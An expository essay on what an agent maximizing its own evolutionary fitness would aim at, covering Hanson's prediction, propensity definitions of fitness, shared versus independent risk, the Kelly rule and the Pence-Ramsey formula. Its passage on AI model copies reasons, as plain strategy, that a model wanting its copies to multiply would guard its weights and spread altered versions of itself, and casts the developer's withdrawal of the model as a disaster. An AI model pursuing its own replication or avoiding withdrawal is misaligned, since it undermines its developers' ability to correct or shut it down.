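# What an explicit fitness maximizer would maximize

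## The prediction that descendants will aim at fitness itself

An explicit fitness maximizer is an agent that represents its own fitness as its goal and chooses actions to raise it. In biology, fitness is an entity's capacity for evolutionary success. Animals do not seem to be agents of this kind, since they eat, fight and mate out of hunger, fear and desire. But the economist Robin Hanson predicts that, after enough further evolution, our descendants, artificial as well as biological, will know that what they value is having more descendants. Biologists and philosophers disagree about how to measure fitness, and maximizing different measures would require different actions, so the prediction does not settle what such an agent would do until someone picks a measure.

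### Natural selection and fitness

Charles Darwin and Alfred Wallace published the theory of natural selection in 1858. It starts from the fact that any population, even one of slow-breeding elephants, would keep growing if nothing checked it. But food runs short, predators and diseases kill, and only some individuals reproduce. Which ones do depends partly on luck and partly on their traits. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* retells one of Darwin's examples. Wolves with long legs run faster, catch more prey and starve less often, so they leave more offspring. The offspring inherit the long legs, and over many generations long legs spread through the population.

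In 1970 the biologist Richard Lewontin reduced the argument to three conditions. Individuals differ in their traits, the differences affect survival and reproduction, and parents' success correlates with that of their offspring. None of these conditions refers to genes, and philosophers still debate whether the same theory explains the spread of cultural habits or changes inside an immune system.

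If fitness is defined as number of offspring, then the statement that the fittest leave the most offspring explains nothing, as critics of Darwinism have long pointed out. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitness*, most philosophers of biology answer by treating fitness as a propensity, meaning a probabilistic disposition. Just as a glass is fragile even if it never breaks, a long-legged wolf can be fitter than its short-legged sister even if lightning kills it before it breeds, because it had the better chances of leaving offspring. This removes the circularity, but philosophers have not agreed on a formula that turns the probabilities of leaving different numbers of offspring into a single measure of fitness.

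### Executing adaptations and maximizing fitness

A hungry wolf does not calculate its chances of leaving offspring. *The Past Explains the Present* (Tooby and Cosmides, 1990) argues that selection on earlier generations left behind mechanisms that produce an animal's behaviour in response to its present surroundings. When that behaviour still helps the animal reproduce, it is because the present happens to resemble the past in the ways the mechanisms depend on. Such an animal is an adaptation executor, meaning that it acts on drives and habits that promoted fitness in the past, without aiming at fitness.

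The human taste for sugar is the standard example. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and AI, discusses it in *Adaptation-Executers, Not Fitness-Maximizers*. Fifty thousand years ago sugar and fat were scarce, and people who liked them found the calories they needed. The taste has not changed, but a scoop of ice cream now holds more sugar, fat and salt than anything our ancestors could find, and a person who eats too much of it may end up with fewer children. Yudkowsky remarks that someone deliberately trying to spread their genes would not touch a cookie unless they were starving, but people eat cookies because they taste good.

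In *Thou Art Godshatter*, Yudkowsky asks why selection never produced an agent that deliberately pursues reproduction, though he thinks such an agent is possible in principle. An organism that valued only reproduction, and knew it had to eat to reproduce, would eat without a separate drive to eat. It would stop eating fatty food once it learned that the food was harmful.

One obstacle was a lack of knowledge. Nobody had the concept of natural selection until less than two centuries ago, and biologists needed another century to understand causes of reproductive success such as reciprocal altruism (favours exchanged over time). Yudkowsky writes that an agent that set out to maximize fitness without knowing these things would "fall flat on its face".

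The other obstacle was the order in which brains evolved. Animals learned from rewards long before any of them could plan far ahead. An animal eats an apple in autumn because it tastes good, without having to work out that sugar turns into fat, that fat lasts through the winter and that survivors mate in spring. When the ancestors of humans became able to plan, they planned how to get more of the rewards they already had. Adding planning to the old rewards was a small change, whereas replacing them all with a single goal would have meant rebuilding the brain, and selection does not redesign whole systems at once. Yudkowsky allows that another billion years of selection might produce a brain with that single goal.

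Both obstacles could be temporary. Knowledge accumulates, and if some of our descendants are artificial, engineers could redesign them as whole systems, which selection cannot do.

### Hanson's argument

Hanson set out his prediction in a December 2021 blog post, *On Evolved Values*. Selection favours behaviour that leaves more descendants in the long run, and therefore favours brains that produce such behaviour. Economists often describe choice using expected utility theory, in which an agent has beliefs (probabilities) and values (a score for each outcome) and picks the action with the highest average score. Hanson argues that an evolved creature described in these terms will act roughly as though it has accurate beliefs and wants many descendants "relative to rivals". He limits the claim to the environments in which selection took place. This limit is necessary because the taste for sugar,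 for example, made people act as though they wanted descendants where calories were scarce, but often fails to do so where ice cream is cheap.

Hanson describes human values as a "big mess of opaque habits and desires". But he thinks that what selection has favoured in humans can "be described concisely and effectively in an abstract way". On his view, then, an agent could adopt that short description as its goal.

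Hanson thinks agents will adopt fitness as an explicit goal because environments vary. Habits that suited one environment carry over unchanged into the next, so a creature guided by many habits may have to change each one separately. A creature with one explicit goal only has to learn the new facts, and its plans change accordingly. Hanson concludes that our distant descendants will probably "directly and abstractly know that they simply value more descendants". He calls this one of the most disturbing theoretical predictions he knows.

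Hanson intends the prediction to cover almost any future in which selection continues. If mobs punish everyone who breaks their norms, selection will favour pleasing the mob as a means to having descendants. If a world government decides who may reproduce, selection will favour gaining influence over that government. Communities or work teams that reproduce as wholes would come to value the reproduction of the whole and of its parts. Spreading a piece of culture is not a substitute for reproducing one's own traits. Hanson says a person who makes the colour purple more popular is still losing if purple does not help reproduce the other traits that led the person to promote it. The only escape he sees is to stop evolution or slow it to a crawl. That would require a strong government over all of civilization, and he expects such a civilization to rot slowly.

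The argument extends a thesis from Hanson's 2009 essay *This is the Dream Time*, which described the present as a brief "dreamtime" between two long ages of adaptive behaviour. Rapid growth has made people rich enough to survive while acting on false beliefs and on values that do not help them reproduce. Hanson argued that this growth cannot last, because income that doubled only once a century would multiply by about 10^3000 in a million years, and the galaxy has some 10^70 atoms. Groups with many children, such as the Hutterites, already grow much faster than their neighbours. He predicted that, unless some central power prevents it, population will catch up with the economy, most people will live near subsistence, and behaviour will become adaptive again. Fifteen years later, in *Dreamtime Drift*, he wrote that he had thought too little about how hard and painful that return might be.

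The dream-time thesis does not require explicit fitness maximizers. Hanson says that our foraging ancestors usually behaved adaptively, and they had no concept of fitness. The 2021 post adds the claim that adaptive behaviour will next come from agents who knowingly aim at fitness.

He later took back part of this. In *More On Evolved Values* he compares the conscious mind to a press secretary, who tries to make a good impression on others. An agent might know its real goal unconsciously while its conscious mind sincerely professes other values, chosen to attract allies. The post also says the agents want "long term evolutionary impact", whereas in 2021 he said they wanted more descendants. These goals are not necessarily the same.

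Hanson recognized in 2021 that the goal was not fully specified, but he called the open questions "subtleties" and "details". One was "whether all kinds of long-term descendants get the same weight", since a grandchild and a remote descendant, or a close copy and a distant one, might count differently. Another was how far the preferences would be "non-monotonic in time and number of descendants", meaning that more descendants, or later ones, might not always be better. The last was how to treat "risks that are correlated or not across descendants", since a single disaster that kills all of them differs from separate accidents that kill a few.

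The prediction depends heavily on that verdict and on the premise that what selection favours has a short description. If different answers to the "details" lead an agent to act differently, then "value more descendants" covers several goals, and the prediction leaves open which of them evolution will produce.

Work on the definition of fitness gives some reason to doubt the premise. In 1990 the philosopher Robert Brandon proposed a general formula for fitness as the expected number of offspring minus a correction that depends on the environment and on how much the number varies. He could not say in general what the correction is, because its form depends on the details of each case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that the formula is a set of measures, not a definition. This is awkward for Hanson because he expects an explicit goal to be an advantage specifically in diverse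 environments, where the correction keeps changing.

He could reasonably reply that the corrections belong to the agent's beliefs about its surroundings, which it updates, while its goal stays short. But this reply works only if one formula holds across all the cases, with the local facts as its inputs. Charles Pence and Grant Ramsey proposed a candidate in 2013, based on the growth of an individual's descendants over an unlimited future, and the encyclopedia calls it promising.

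### Three claims about maximizing

People who say that evolution maximizes fitness may be making any of three claims, and each needs its own evidence.

The weakest claim is the historical one that selection raised some quantity, which implies nothing about purposes. The philosopher Agnes Callard made this point to Hanson on their podcast, Minds Almost Meeting, using the example of a hill. Rounder objects tend to roll to the bottom, and objects that stay on the hill for a long time may become rounder. The hill affects the objects' positions and shapes, but it would be strange to say that it was trying to. Even the historical claim is open to dispute, because a type's success can depend on what its rivals do.

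A different claim is that an organism behaves as if it were maximizing the quantity. Testing this requires watching the organism in more than one environment. Tooby and Cosmides discuss the Israeli kibbutzim, where unrelated children grew up together in small groups from their earliest years and as adults took little sexual interest in one another. They explain this by a mechanism that treats a shared early childhood as a sign of kinship and dampens desire. Among foragers, children raised together this closely were commonly relatives, so the mechanism prevented inbreeding. An observer there could not have distinguished it from deliberate calculation, but in the kibbutz the same mechanism ruled out suitable partners.

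The strongest claim is that the agent represents fitness as its goal. This can be tested by observing what the agent does when it learns that a habit no longer serves fitness. An explicit maximizer raised in a kibbutz would consult the family trees and treat its unrelated childhood playmates as possible mates. Tooby and Cosmides call it a "seductive error" to infer such a goal from natural selection, because this confuses the process with the minds it shaped. Nor can we infer high fitness from the goal, since an agent could sincerely aim at fitness and do badly at it for lack of knowledge.

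Hanson does not make this error. He argues from a premise about behaviour to a conclusion about goals, and he supports that step with the concise description and the variety of environments. Whether any agent could compute its own fitness well enough for the step to hold is a separate dispute.

### Five choices in any definition

An agent cannot act on a goal that does not rank its options. Turning "maximize your fitness" into a usable instruction requires five choices.

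- What to count. Offspring are one candidate, and copies of genes or control of resources are others. A reader who commented on *On Evolved Values* predicted a future in which most agents are small and care about replicating, while most territory belongs to agents that care about holding territory. The replicators win a count of heads and the landholders win a count of resources.
- Over what time. A bird that hatches a large brood is ahead on the day of hatching, and behind a month later if the food runs out and all the chicks starve. Speed matters as well: of two types with equal numbers of offspring, the one that breeds at half the age spreads faster in a growing population.
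- How to weigh risk. Suppose that each member of one type leaves two offspring every year and then dies, while each member of another leaves one in odd years and three in even years. Both average two. After two years a single founder of the steady type has four descendants and a founder of the variable type has three.
- Relative to whom. A type with 10 members among 100 that doubles while the rest triple has gained 10 members, and its share has fallen from 10 per cent to about 7. Hanson's phrase "relative to rivals" suggests that the share is what matters, but he does not say which rivals.
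- For which unit. Some genes spread although they do nothing for the reproduction of the organisms that carry them, so the gene can gain while the organism does not. Biologists also use inclusive fitness, which credits an individual with its effects on the reproduction of relatives. Hanson expects a community that reproduces as a whole to value the reproduction of the whole and of every part, but where the interests of the parts conflict, an agent cannot maximize for all of them at once.

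## Expected offspring and the weighing of risk

A fitness maximizer would most obviously maximize its number of offspring, but it has to choose before it knows how many each option will bring, so it needs a number it can calculate from the probabilities of the possible outcomes. Philosophers of biology also needed such a number, to defend the theory of natural selection against the charge that it is empty.

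### The tautology problem

Biologists have often defined fitness by its results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes C. H. Waddington, who wrote in 1968 that the fittest individuals are those "most effective in leaving gametes to the next generation". Critics can call this definition circular, because it counts whichever animals breed most as the fittest. It also would not help an animal that wanted to be fit, since the animal could learn its fitness only after it had finished breeding.

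Robert Brandon in 1978, and Susan Mills and John Beatty in 1979, proposed that fitness is a propensity to leave offspring, so a wolf killed by lightning could have been fitter than the sister that outlived it.

Such a propensity is a whole list of probabilities, one for each possible number of offspring, whereas comparing two organisms, or two plans, takes a single number. Brandon's first proposal, which Pence and Ramsey (2013), in *A New Foundation for the Propensity Interpretation of Fitness*, call the standard model, was the expected number of offspring:

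A(O, E) = Σ P(Q_i) × Q_i

Here O is the organism, E is its environment, Q_i is a possible number of offspring and P(Q_i) is the probability of that number. In *The Two Faces of Fitness*, Sober (2001) describes an organism with a 50 per cent chance of no offspring, a 25 per cent chance of one, a 12.5 per cent chance of two and a 12.5 per cent chance of three. Multiplying each number by its probability and adding the results gives an expected 0.875 offspring.

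An agent that maximized expected offspring would calculate the expected number for each available action and choose the action with the highest. It would ignore everything else about the odds. Given a choice between one offspring for certain and an even chance of three or none, it would gamble, because the gamble yields 1.5 offspring on average, and it would gamble again at every later opportunity.

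The same agent could still be cautious about food. Okasha (2011), in *Optimal Choice in the Face of Risk*, considers an animal choosing between five units of food for certain and an equal chance of one or nine units. If each extra unit adds fewer offspring than the one before, the certain five units produce more offspring on average, so the agent will choose them. It is cautious about food only because of these diminishing returns, and is indifferent to risk in the number of offspring itself.

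### Averages and growth

Offspring have offspring of their own, so a population multiplies from one generation to the next, and the average of the yearly figures can overstate how fast. The steady type that leaves two offspring every year and the variable type that alternates between one and three come from an example that Brandon gave in 1990. The steady type's lead, four descendants to three after two years, widens quickly. After ten years a single founder of the steady type has 2^10 = 1,024 descendants, and a founder of the variable type has only 3^5 = 243. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy prints 512 for the steady type, which is the number after nine years.)

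The average that does predict growth is the geometric mean. If a population starts with N_0 members and multiplies by f_1 in the first year, f_2 in the second and so on, then after T years it has

N_T = N_0 × f_1 × f_2 × … × f_T

members. A constant yearly factor g would lead to the same number if g^T equalled the product of all the f's, so g is the Tth root of that product. For Brandon's variable type it is the square root of 1 × 3, or about 1.73, against 2 for the steady type.

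Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so log g is the ordinary average of the logarithms of the yearly factors. If the factors are random and independent from year to year, the law of large numbers applies to this average, and over a long enough time the population's growth rate will almost certainly approach the expected logarithm of its yearly factor. The geometric mean is always below the arithmetic mean unless the factor never varies.

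A population can be virtually certain to die out even when the arithmetic mean of its yearly growth factors is above 1. Sober takes an example from Richard Lewontin and Dan Cohen, in which a population has a 90 per cent chance each year of multiplying by 1.1 and a 10 per cent chance of multiplying by 0.3. The arithmetic mean is 1.02, so the expected size rises by 2 per cent a year. The geometric mean is about 0.97, so the population is virtually certain to die out. If we followed a very large number of such populations for 1,000 years, nearly all would vanish, and the few that became enormous would account for the rising average.

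In 1977 the biologist John Gillespie expressed the effect as a correction to the mean. When all the members of a type have their good and bad years together, fitness is approximately the mean number of offspring minus half the variance (the average squared distance from the mean). The approximation is accurate only when the mean is near one and the variance is small. For Brandon's variable type it gives 1.5, but the true figure is 1.73. For an even chance of three offspring or none it gives 0.375, but the geometric mean is zero because one bad year leaves nobody alive.

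Brandon's corrected formula of 1990 subtracts a term from his original one:

A*(O, E) = Σ P(Q_i) × Q_i − f(E, σ²)

Here σ² is the variance, and f is the correction that Brandon could not specify in general. It can be half the variance, but in other cases it has to behave quite differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that selection sometimes favours more variance where average fitness is low, and that the lopsidedness of the distribution can also matter. Pence and Ramsey complain that Brandon "traded a single equation for an infinite disjunction of equations".

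The biologist Frank (2011) warns that the rule of maximizing the geometric mean is true only in special cases and "misleads as often as it helps", so it is not a general replacement for Brandon's formula. Whether the rule holds depends on whether the members of a type have their bad luck together or separately.

### Shared and independent risk

A harsh winter is a shared risk because it affects every member of a population at once. Predation is often an independent risk, since a hawk that takes one bird may leave the next alone. Gillespie found that independent risk carries a much smaller penalty, equal to the variance divided by N, the size of the whole population.

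Sober retells one of Gillespie's examples, in which a bird lays ten eggs in a place where only one nest in ten escapes predators. If it puts all ten eggs in one nest, it has a 90 per cent chance of raising no young. If it builds two nests with five eggs each, the chance falls to 81 per cent. The expected number of young is one in both cases, but the second nest cuts the variance from 9 to 4.5. By Gillespie's formula, that reduction is equivalent to an extra 0.45 expected offspring in a population of ten birds, but only 0.00045 in a population of 10,000, because the good and bad luck of so many birds nearly cancels out.

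Sober concludes that fitness is not always a propensity of the organism. The number of other birds may have no effect on how a bird breeds, yet it appears in the formula for that bird's fitness. An explicit maximizer would face the same problem in practice. Even if it knew the odds of its own gambles perfectly, it would also have to know how large the population is and who else wins or loses when it does.

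Most real risks are partly shared and partly independent. The economist Arthur Robson gave a rule for such mixtures in *A biological basis for expected and non-expected utility* (1996). For each possible state of the environment, such as a wet or a dry year, take the ordinary average over independent luck, which gives the type's mean output r(s) in that state. Then take the expected logarithm over the states:

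long-run growth = Σ p(s) × log r(s)

where p(s) is the probability of state s. Heller and Nehama describe the same rule as logarithmic utility for shared risk combined with linear utility for independent risk.

The rule can favour choices that look foolish to the individual making them. Okasha explains one of Robson's examples with two lotteries. In the first, one coin flip determines whether everybody leaves nine offspring or everybody leaves one. In the second, each individual flips a separate coin for 8.5 offspring or one. An individual who thinks only of its own offspring should prefer the first lottery, which offers the same chances and a better prize. But a large population that plays the second multiplies by 4.75 every generation, while one that plays the first multiplies by only 3 per generation in the long run.

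Okasha also describes an argument, which he credits to Philip Curry and Alan Grafen, that makes the second choice look sensible. It says the individual should value its number of offspring divided by the population's average. When everybody leaves nine offspring, an individual that leaves nine gains nothing on the others, but one that leaves 8.5 in a year when everybody else leaves one has 8.5 times the average. If all the others are playing the first lottery, an individual who switches to the second can expect about 2.6 times the average number of offspring. Okasha thinks this preference would be hard to evolve, because keeping track of relative numbers is "probably outright impossible for most organisms". Tracking them would be easier for an agent that could read population statistics.

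This makes Hanson's phrase "relative to rivals" somewhat more specific. Hanson knew of Robson's result long before he made his prediction. In a 1997 mailing-list post, *Evolved Preferences*, he wrote that evolution should have made us nearly indifferent to independent risks and strongly averse to correlated ones. He suggested that this might be why people worry less about car accidents and heart attacks than about war, ecological collapse or a plague. So there was already a candidate answer for at least one of the "details" he left open in 2021, the treatment of correlated risks.

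Some experimental evidence suggests that people treat shared risk differently from individual risk. Robson and Robalino (2025), in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*, report experiments by Ryan Oprea and Robalino in which subjects stacked up to 50 boxes. A laser then fired at a random height. Subjects earned money for each box if it missed the stack, and nothing if it hit. Someone indifferent to risk would stack 25. Playing alone, subjects stacked 19.5 on average. They stacked slightly fewer when the same laser also decided the earnings of 30 other people, even in a version where their choice did not affect those earnings. The extra caution disappeared in a version where the others won when the subject lost.

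The effect was statistically significant but small. In the version where subjects also chose for the others, the estimated measure of risk tolerance fell by about 0.012 from 0.738. An explicit fitness maximizer would not show this effect, since sharing a risk with 30 strangers makes no difference to the growth of a large population. Robson and Robalino suggest that the subjects may be following a rule of thumb, which would make them adaptation executors.

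### A thousand copies

Suppose a type consists of 1,000 copies. In each round, a copy can either play safe and leave one copy, or gamble and leave three copies or none with equal chance. The gamble yields 1.5 copies on average, so an agent that maximizes expected offspring always takes it.

If each copy flips its own coin, the first round leaves about 1,500 copies, rarely more than 100 above or below that, and ten rounds leave about 57,700. If one coin decides for all of them, the expected number is the same, but the first round leaves either 3,000 copies or none. The type survives ten rounds only if the coin comes up heads ten times in a row, which has a probability of 1 in 1,024.

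A better way to play the single coin is to have a fraction x of the copies gamble in each round while the rest play safe. The population then multiplies by 1 + 2x on heads and by 1 − x on tails, and the geometric mean of these factors is highest when x is one quarter. If 250 of 1,000 copies gamble, heads leaves 1,500 and tails leaves 750.

| Policy | Expected copies after ten rounds | What usually happens |
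|---|---|---|
| All play safe | 1,000 | 1,000 copies |
| All gamble, separate coins | 57,665 | Close to the expected number |
| All gamble, one coin | 57,665 | Extinction (1,023 times in 1,024) |
| A quarter gamble, one coin | 3,247 | About 1,800 copies after five heads and five tails |

Biologists call a policy like the last one bet-hedging. Okasha points out that if each action leads to zero offspring in at least one state of the environment, a type that always does the same thing will eventually go extinct, and only mixing actions can prevent this. But identical copies that reason identically from the same information will all do the same thing. To act differently, they need something that differs between them, such as a private random number that each copy uses to decide whether to gamble, so that one in four does.

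Copies of an AI model are close to the single-coin case. They run on the same weights, the numbers learned in training, so a request that misleads one copy will probably mislead the others, and an attacker who finds a way to break one can use it on all of them. Some risks affect only one copy, such as its customer going out of business, but if the developer withdraws the model, every copy stops.

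Even a small correlation between the copies' outcomes removes most of the protection that comes from having many copies. Suppose any two of the 1,000 gambling copies have outcomes with a correlation of 0.1, on a scale where 0 means separate coins and 1 means a single coin. The number of copies after one round would then typically differ from 1,500 by about 476, compared with 47 for separate coins. The 1,000 copies spread their risk only about as well as ten independent ones would, and a million copies would do hardly any better. A model that wanted its copies to multiply in the long run could therefore take risks with one copy's task that it should refuse to take with anything that depends on the weights. It could also lower the correlation by spreading altered versions of itself, provided that it counted those as its own.

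The penalty for shared risk also depends on whether reproduction happens in rounds, as assumed so far, or continuously. If a population grows continuously, at rate r_1 in good times and r_2 in bad times, and spends half its time in each, its long-run growth rate is the average of r_1 and r_2. Growth rates are already logarithms of growth factors, so averaging them brings no further penalty. Robatto and Szentes (2017), in *On the biological foundation of risk preferences*, conclude that in such a model only disasters make shared risk worse than independent risk. Robson and Larry Samuelson replied that the difference usually returns once fertility or mortality depends on age, for instance when animals have to grow up before they breed. A new copy of an AI model can start work at once, so ordinary changes in demand may carry little penalty, although withdrawal of the model would still count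 as a disaster.

### The Kelly rule and Samuelson's objection

Investors face the same problem, because reinvested money multiplies. John Kelly of Bell Labs worked out the solution in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate* (1956). He imagined a gambler who receives tips over a noisy wire. Each tip is right with probability q and wrong with probability p, and the gambler can bet on it at even odds. If he stakes a fraction x of his money every time, then W wins and L losses turn a starting sum V_0 into

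V = V_0 × (1 + x)^W × (1 − x)^L

In the long run the growth rate per bet approaches q log(1 + x) + p log(1 − x). This is highest when q/(1 + x) equals p/(1 − x), which gives x = q − p. A gambler with a 60 per cent chance of winning should stake 20 per cent of what he has.

At that stake his money typically grows by about 2 per cent per bet. If he doubles the stake to 40 per cent, the average outcome improves, but his money typically shrinks slightly. Staking everything maximizes the expected sum, but if he keeps playing he is certain to lose it all. An online lesson, *The Kelly Criterion*, starts a player with $100 and 300 flips of a 60 per cent coin. Betting a dollar each time earns about $60. Staking 20 per cent of his money each time would typically turn the $100 into about $42,000.

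The quarter of the copies that should gamble on a single coin is also the Kelly stake for a bet that pays two to one with an even chance of winning. Kelly noted an exception that also applies to reproduction. A gambler whose wife lets him bet one dollar a week but forbids him to reinvest the winnings should maximize his expected winnings on each bet. The logarithm is appropriate only where gains can multiply, so an agent whose offspring were all sterile should not use it.

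Lawrence Blume and David Easley applied this reasoning to whole markets in *Evolution and Market Behavior* (1992). In their model, investors bet against one another on which assets will pay. Among investors who save the same share of their wealth, those whose bets have the highest expected logarithmic growth eventually own almost everything. An investor with accurate beliefs and logarithmic utility bets this way. An investor with equally accurate beliefs but a different attitude to risk can make no mistakes by their own standards and still see their share of the market shrink to nothing. A high saving rate can make up for worse bets.

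The economist Paul Samuelson denied that such results give everybody a reason to follow the Kelly rule. In *The “Fallacy” of Maximizing the Geometric Mean in Long Sequences* (1971, reprinted in 2011), he argued that however long the series of bets, the rule falls well short of maximizing expected utility for some investors. With the 60 per cent coin, a person whose utility is proportional to wealth should stake everything on each flip, while a more cautious person, whose utility is −1 divided by wealth, should stake about 10 per cent. Neither figure moves towards the Kelly stake of 20 per cent as the number of flips increases.

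Samuelson granted that the Kelly bettor would almost always end up richer. In a later paper, *Why We Should Not Make Mean Log of Wealth Big* (reprinted in 2011), he wrote that such a person "will, with odds that go to one as N soars, beat me". He did not mind, because beating others most of the time was not his goal. Ziemba (2016), in *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections*, defends the Kelly rule on the grounds that it maximizes median wealth and reaches large targets in the shortest time. These are good reasons only for someone who cares about the median or about reaching a target.

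An agent whose only goal is fitness has no separate taste for risk. If fitness means long-run growth, Samuelson's objection does not apply to the agent, because the logarithm follows from the fact that offspring multiply. Kelly similarly insisted that his rule had nothing to do with how the gambler valued money. But if fitness means the expected number of descendants at some future date, the agent is in the same position as the person who stakes everything. It already knows that it will almost certainly die out, and by its own measure 1 chance in 1,024 of having 59 million copies is worth the risk. Samuelson's objection therefore applies to the choice between these definitions, which the goal of maximizing fitness does not settle.

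Hanson's argument favours one of the definitions because he is predicting which agents evolution will leave behind. After enough rounds of shared risk, the survivors will almost certainly be agents that acted to maximize long-run growth. That is a reason to expect such agents, but it doesn't give an agent that already values expected descendants a reason to change its mind.

The prediction also depends on how much of the world we count. Suppose there are 1,024 isolated islands with 1,000 copies on each, and each island flips its own coin every round. If all the copies gamble for ten rounds, they survive on one island on average, and that island holds 59 million of them. If only a quarter gamble in each round, the expected total across all the islands is about 3.3 million. The type that always gambles is ahead on the total count because the risk, though shared within each island, is independent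 between islands. But there is a 37 per cent chance that this type has died out everywhere by then, and its extinction becomes almost certain with more rounds unless the survivors can resettle the empty islands.

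## Growth, time horizon and persistence

In the examples so far, all parents bred at the same age and every offspring bred as well as its parent. In real lineages, some offspring are sterile and some parents breed much earlier than others, so an agent that counts only its own offspring can pick a plan that leaves it with fewer descendants than another plan would.

### Counting past the first generation

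Some fruit flies carry a mutation called grandchildless. A fly with the mutation has the same expected number of offspring as other flies, but all its offspring are sterile, so its line ends with them. Pence and Ramsey call this the problem of delayed selection. Counting grandchildren instead of children would solve the problem for fruit flies, but in other species a mutation can take dozens of generations to cause sterility, so no fixed number of generations is sure to be enough.

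Pence and Ramsey argue that counting only fertile children already takes grandchildren into account, because the only reason to leave out sterile children is that they will produce none. Fertility also varies by degree, so each child would need a weight. The right weight would be the child's own fitness, which makes the definition circular. An agent could still plan this way, as a chess player values a position by the positions it leads to, but it would then be looking many generations ahead.

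The timing of births matters too. Suppose an early breeder leaves two offspring at age one and dies, while a late breeder leaves three at age two and dies. The early type doubles every year, and the late type triples every two years, growing by a factor of about 1.73 a year. The early type therefore pulls ahead even though each late breeder has more offspring. It does so as fast as Brandon's steady type pulled ahead of his variable one.

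Biologists have a separate measure for each side of this comparison. Lifetime output, written R0, is the expected number of offspring over a whole life, whenever they are born. It is 2 for the early breeder and 3 for the late one. The growth rate, written r, is the rate per unit of time at which a type multiplies. If all births come at a single age T, then r = ln(R0)/T, which gives 0.69 a year for the early breeder and 0.55 for the late one. If births are spread over several ages, r is the number that satisfies

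Σ b(a) × e^(−ra) = 1

where b(a) is the expected number of offspring at age a, allowing for the chance of dying before then. An animal that leaves one offspring at age one and another at age two has the same lifetime output as the early breeder, but its type multiplies by only 1.62 a year.

An agent that maximized lifetime output would wait for the third offspring, while one that maximized its growth rate would breed earlier. Neither policy is right everywhere, partly because crowding can make lifetime output the better guide. Early breeding can also be a disadvantage when numbers are falling. If hard times cut both types to an average of half an offspring each, the early type's numbers halve every year and the late type's every two years.

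This dependence on whether a population is growing or shrinking was one reason the philosopher André Ariew and Richard Lewontin, in *The Confusions of Fitness* (2004), denied that any single number can serve as fitness. Abrams (2009), in *The Unity of Fitness*, discusses several other cases that they and the biologist Costas Krimbas raised. In a sexual species, for example, the number of grandchildren depends on whom the children mate with. Parents can also help their grandchildren, without having more children themselves, by changing the surroundings the grandchildren will grow up in. Ariew and Lewontin wanted a number to predict how common each type becomes, and they argued that different cases call for different measures.

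### A formula for the unlimited future

Pence and Ramsey proposed a formula that takes in all of an individual's descendants over an unlimited future:

F = exp( lim(t→∞) (1/t) × ∫ Pr(ω) × ln φ(ω, t) dω )

ω is one possible history of the individual's descendants, which specifies who is born, when, and how many offspring each has. Pr(ω) is the probability of that history, and φ(ω, t) is the number of descendants alive at time t if it happens. The integral averages the logarithm of this number over all possible histories, weighted by probability. Dividing by t turns total growth into growth per year. The limit is the value this yearly figure approaches as t increases without end, so nobody has to choose a final date. The exponential turns the logarithm back into a growth factor.

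For the early breeder, φ is 2^t, so (ln φ)/t is ln 2 and F is 2. The same steps give an F of 1.73 for the late breeder. The fruit fly with sterile offspring soon has no descendants, so its F is zero. In simple cases where growth varies from year to year, F is the geometric mean of the yearly growth factors.

Mathematical biologists had already found the same quantity. Shripad Tuljapurkar derived its logarithm to describe populations in randomly varying environments, and in 1985 Joel Cohen and Christopher Heyde used it to study striped bass in the Potomac River. Pence and Ramsey report that it gave a highly accurate average growth rate, so finite data can be enough to estimate a quantity defined over an infinite future.

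The formula counts every descendant equally. Ramsey had earlier objected to long-term measures because relatedness halves with each generation in a sexual species, so an organism's descendants are eventually hardly more related to it than to its neighbours. He and Pence now answer that one either is a descendant of a given organism or is not. This would settle whether all long-term descendants get the same weight, one of the "details" that Hanson left open, but only by definition.

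Pence and Ramsey need three conditions to guarantee that the limit exists:

- Demographic weak ergodicity, which they take to ensure that the line has some chance of surviving to any future time.
- A stationary random process, which means that the odds of good and bad years do not change as time passes.
- A bound on the average logarithm of growth, which they describe as purely technical.

They admit that these conditions exclude any population with density dependence, where crowding changes birth and death rates, or with chaotic dynamics, where tiny differences in starting numbers lead to very different numbers later. They therefore concede that the formula is not a complete general account of fitness, and they refer readers to more complex models from adaptive dynamics, a field that studies whether rare new types can spread.

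No population can grow forever in a limited space, so crowding is too common to treat as an exception. Suppose one lineage levels off at ten members and another at ten million. If we apply the formula anyway, both have an F of exactly 1, because ln φ stays fixed while t keeps increasing. Hanson argued that growth must end long before a million years have passed. If so, an agent that maximized F would be indifferent among all plans under which its line survives at a constant size.

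The formula also does not fully answer Ariew and Lewontin, because they were concerned with types and F is the fitness of an individual. Pence and Ramsey argue that a type's fitness is either the average fitness of its members or depends on their fitness together with other factors, such as heritability. But if other factors are needed to predict how common a type will become, F alone is not enough.

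A more basic difficulty is that F is zero for any line that has a chance of dying out, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity and so the average logarithm is too. Pence and Ramsey compare an organism that always leaves one offspring with an organism that has an even chance of leaving two or none. F is 1 for the first and 0 for the second, which seems right, because the second organism's line is almost certain to die out. But if the second organism instead had a 99 per cent chance of leaving 100 offspring and a 1 per cent chance of leaving none, its F would still be zero, and it would still rank below the first.

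Every real organism has some chance of dying childless, so it would have a fitness of zero. Requiring that the line might survive does not help, because the average logarithm stays finite only if the line cannot die out. Pence and Ramsey call their assumption about survival "biologically unrealistic" and suggest treating a population as extinct once it falls below some small number. Substituting that number for zero keeps the logarithm finite. But any lineage that is certain to die out eventually then has an F of 1, however large it becomes first, because its years of growth add nothing to an average over infinite time.

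### Fitness over a stated period

In *Fitness: static or dynamic?*, Takacs and Bourrat (2021) object that fitness differences calculated in the limit of infinite time are unlikely to match those that drive selection over the next 1 to 100 generations. Biologists often want to explain these short-term differences.

Abrams avoids the problem by making fitness relative to a chosen effect and a chosen period. On his definition, type A is fitter than type B over a period if A is more likely than B to have the larger proportional increase in its share of the population by the end. So a type that spreads for a long time, but then uses up a resource it needs and dies out, is fitter over the shorter period and less fit over the longer one. Abrams does not regard this as a contradiction, because spreading for a while and lasting for longer are different effects and can have different causes.

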